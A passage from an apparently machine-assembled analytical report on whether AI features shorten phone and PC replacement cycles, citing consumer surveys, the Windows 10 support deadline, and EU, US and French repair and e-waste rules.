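The price rise makes it harder to judge the effect of AI features, which might have shortened replacement times if phones had stayed cheap. But the survey had already found an average of 29 months in 2025, well beyond the 20 months people now say they plan for. TechRadar's *Smartphone shipments have dropped to a 14-year low* also reports that memory was only part of the cause, because buyers were keeping their phones for longer than analysts had estimated.

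Surveys of what people want point in different directions. In a poll of Android Authority readers, only 5% were excited about yearly phone launches, while 42% were losing interest and 34% did not care (Oberoi, 2026, *We asked how you feel about yearly smartphone launches*). These readers follow phones closely, so the general public is probably even less excited. In a separate survey by the same website, readers wanted reliability and software that would last for several years (Mehta, 2026, *Surveys reveal what people want from new phones, and it's refreshingly boring*).

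The strongest evidence on the other side comes from India, where 68% of consumers told CyberMedia Research that they prioritised AI features when buying a phone. IANS's *68 pc consumers prioritise AI features while buying smartphones* (2026) also reports that 25% would put AI first when choosing between similarly priced phones, while 60% wanted a balance of AI and good hardware. This suggests that AI can help one brand win a sale from another, but it does not show that people buy a new phone sooner.

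Phone makers seem to hope that AI features will persuade people to replace their phones. Wang (2026), in *AI phones could exceed half of smartphone shipments by 2027*, reports that they are adding these features to mid-priced phones to support replacement demand while raising prices. If AI phones pass half of shipments, that will not prove that the plan worked, because almost any new phone will soon count as an AI phone.

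Apple could run a better test with its own records. Apple Intelligence works on the iPhone 15 Pro but not on the ordinary iPhone 15, which came out on the same day. Pro buyers may upgrade more often anyway, so Apple would need to compare both groups with owners of the iPhone 14 and 14 Pro, neither of which can run Apple Intelligence. If AI features lead people to upgrade sooner, owners of the ordinary iPhone 15 should be replacing their phones unusually early.

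### AI PCs and the end of Windows 10

Sales of personal computers rose in 2025, but the end of free support for Windows 10 is a simpler explanation than AI. Microsoft stopped providing free security updates for most copies of Windows 10 in October, and many older computers do not meet the requirements for Windows 11. Shipments grew by about 9% in the third quarter as businesses and households replaced older machines.

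PC makers had hoped that AI would persuade more people to buy new computers. Microsoft's Copilot+ features, introduced in 2024, require a computer with a fast AI processor and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. In January 2026 Kevin Terwilliger, who manages products at Dell, said that consumers were not choosing computers for their AI and that AI probably confused them.

The Windows deadline shows that software can make people replace working hardware, but it did so by ending security updates, which left owners of older PCs facing growing risks if they did nothing. An owner whose AI model is a year old faces no such pressure. Microsoft also had to soften the deadline by offering consumers another year of security updates for $30, which it made free in the European Economic Area after complaints from consumer groups.

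### Rules on repair, updates and waste

European rules make it more expensive to sell phones that people soon throw away. Since June 2025, phone makers in the European Union have had to supply important spare parts for seven years after they stop selling a model. Batteries must keep at least 80% of their capacity after 800 charges. Operating-system updates must be free for at least five years after sales end, although the wording covers only updates that the maker provides. From February 2027, most portable devices must also have batteries that their owners can replace.

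A separate directive, which member states had to apply by July 2026, requires manufacturers to repair phones and certain other products at a reasonable price, even after the guarantee has expired. A customer who chooses a repair under the guarantee gets another year of cover.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require companies that sell connected products to fix security problems for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A company could still sell a gadget with a short expected life, but it would have to tell customers when support will end, which would make it harder to charge the price of a longer-lasting one.

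American repair rules vary by state. California requires makers of electronics that cost $100 or more to supply parts, tools and repair instructions for seven years after they last make a product. Oregon also restricts the use of software to reject replacement parts, which could affect a company that wants its device to accept only its own model cartridges.

Planned obsolescence has been a crime in France since 2015. The penalties are up to two years in prison and a fine of €300,000, which courts can raise to 5% of a company's annual sales. Proving that a company deliberately shortened a product's life is hard, and French authorities have used consumer law instead. In 2020 Apple agreed to pay €25 million for failing to tell iPhone owners that an update could slow down phones with old batteries. The maker of a fixed-model device would be difficult to prosecute if it clearly said that nobody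 could update the model, since the device would keep working as well as it did when new.

Waste rules add a cost for every device sold. European producers must help pay for collecting and treating their old products. The fee for one phone is small, but a company that sells twice as many devices to the same number of customers pays it twice as often. The world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, and only 22% of it was officially documented as properly collected and recycled. Replacing a small card instead of a whole machine would reduce both the fee and the waste.

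The rules on spare parts put a heavier burden on companies that release new models often. A company that launches a phone every year and sells each one for a year will eventually have to stock parts for eight models at once. If it launches one every three years and sells each for three, it needs parts for only three or four.
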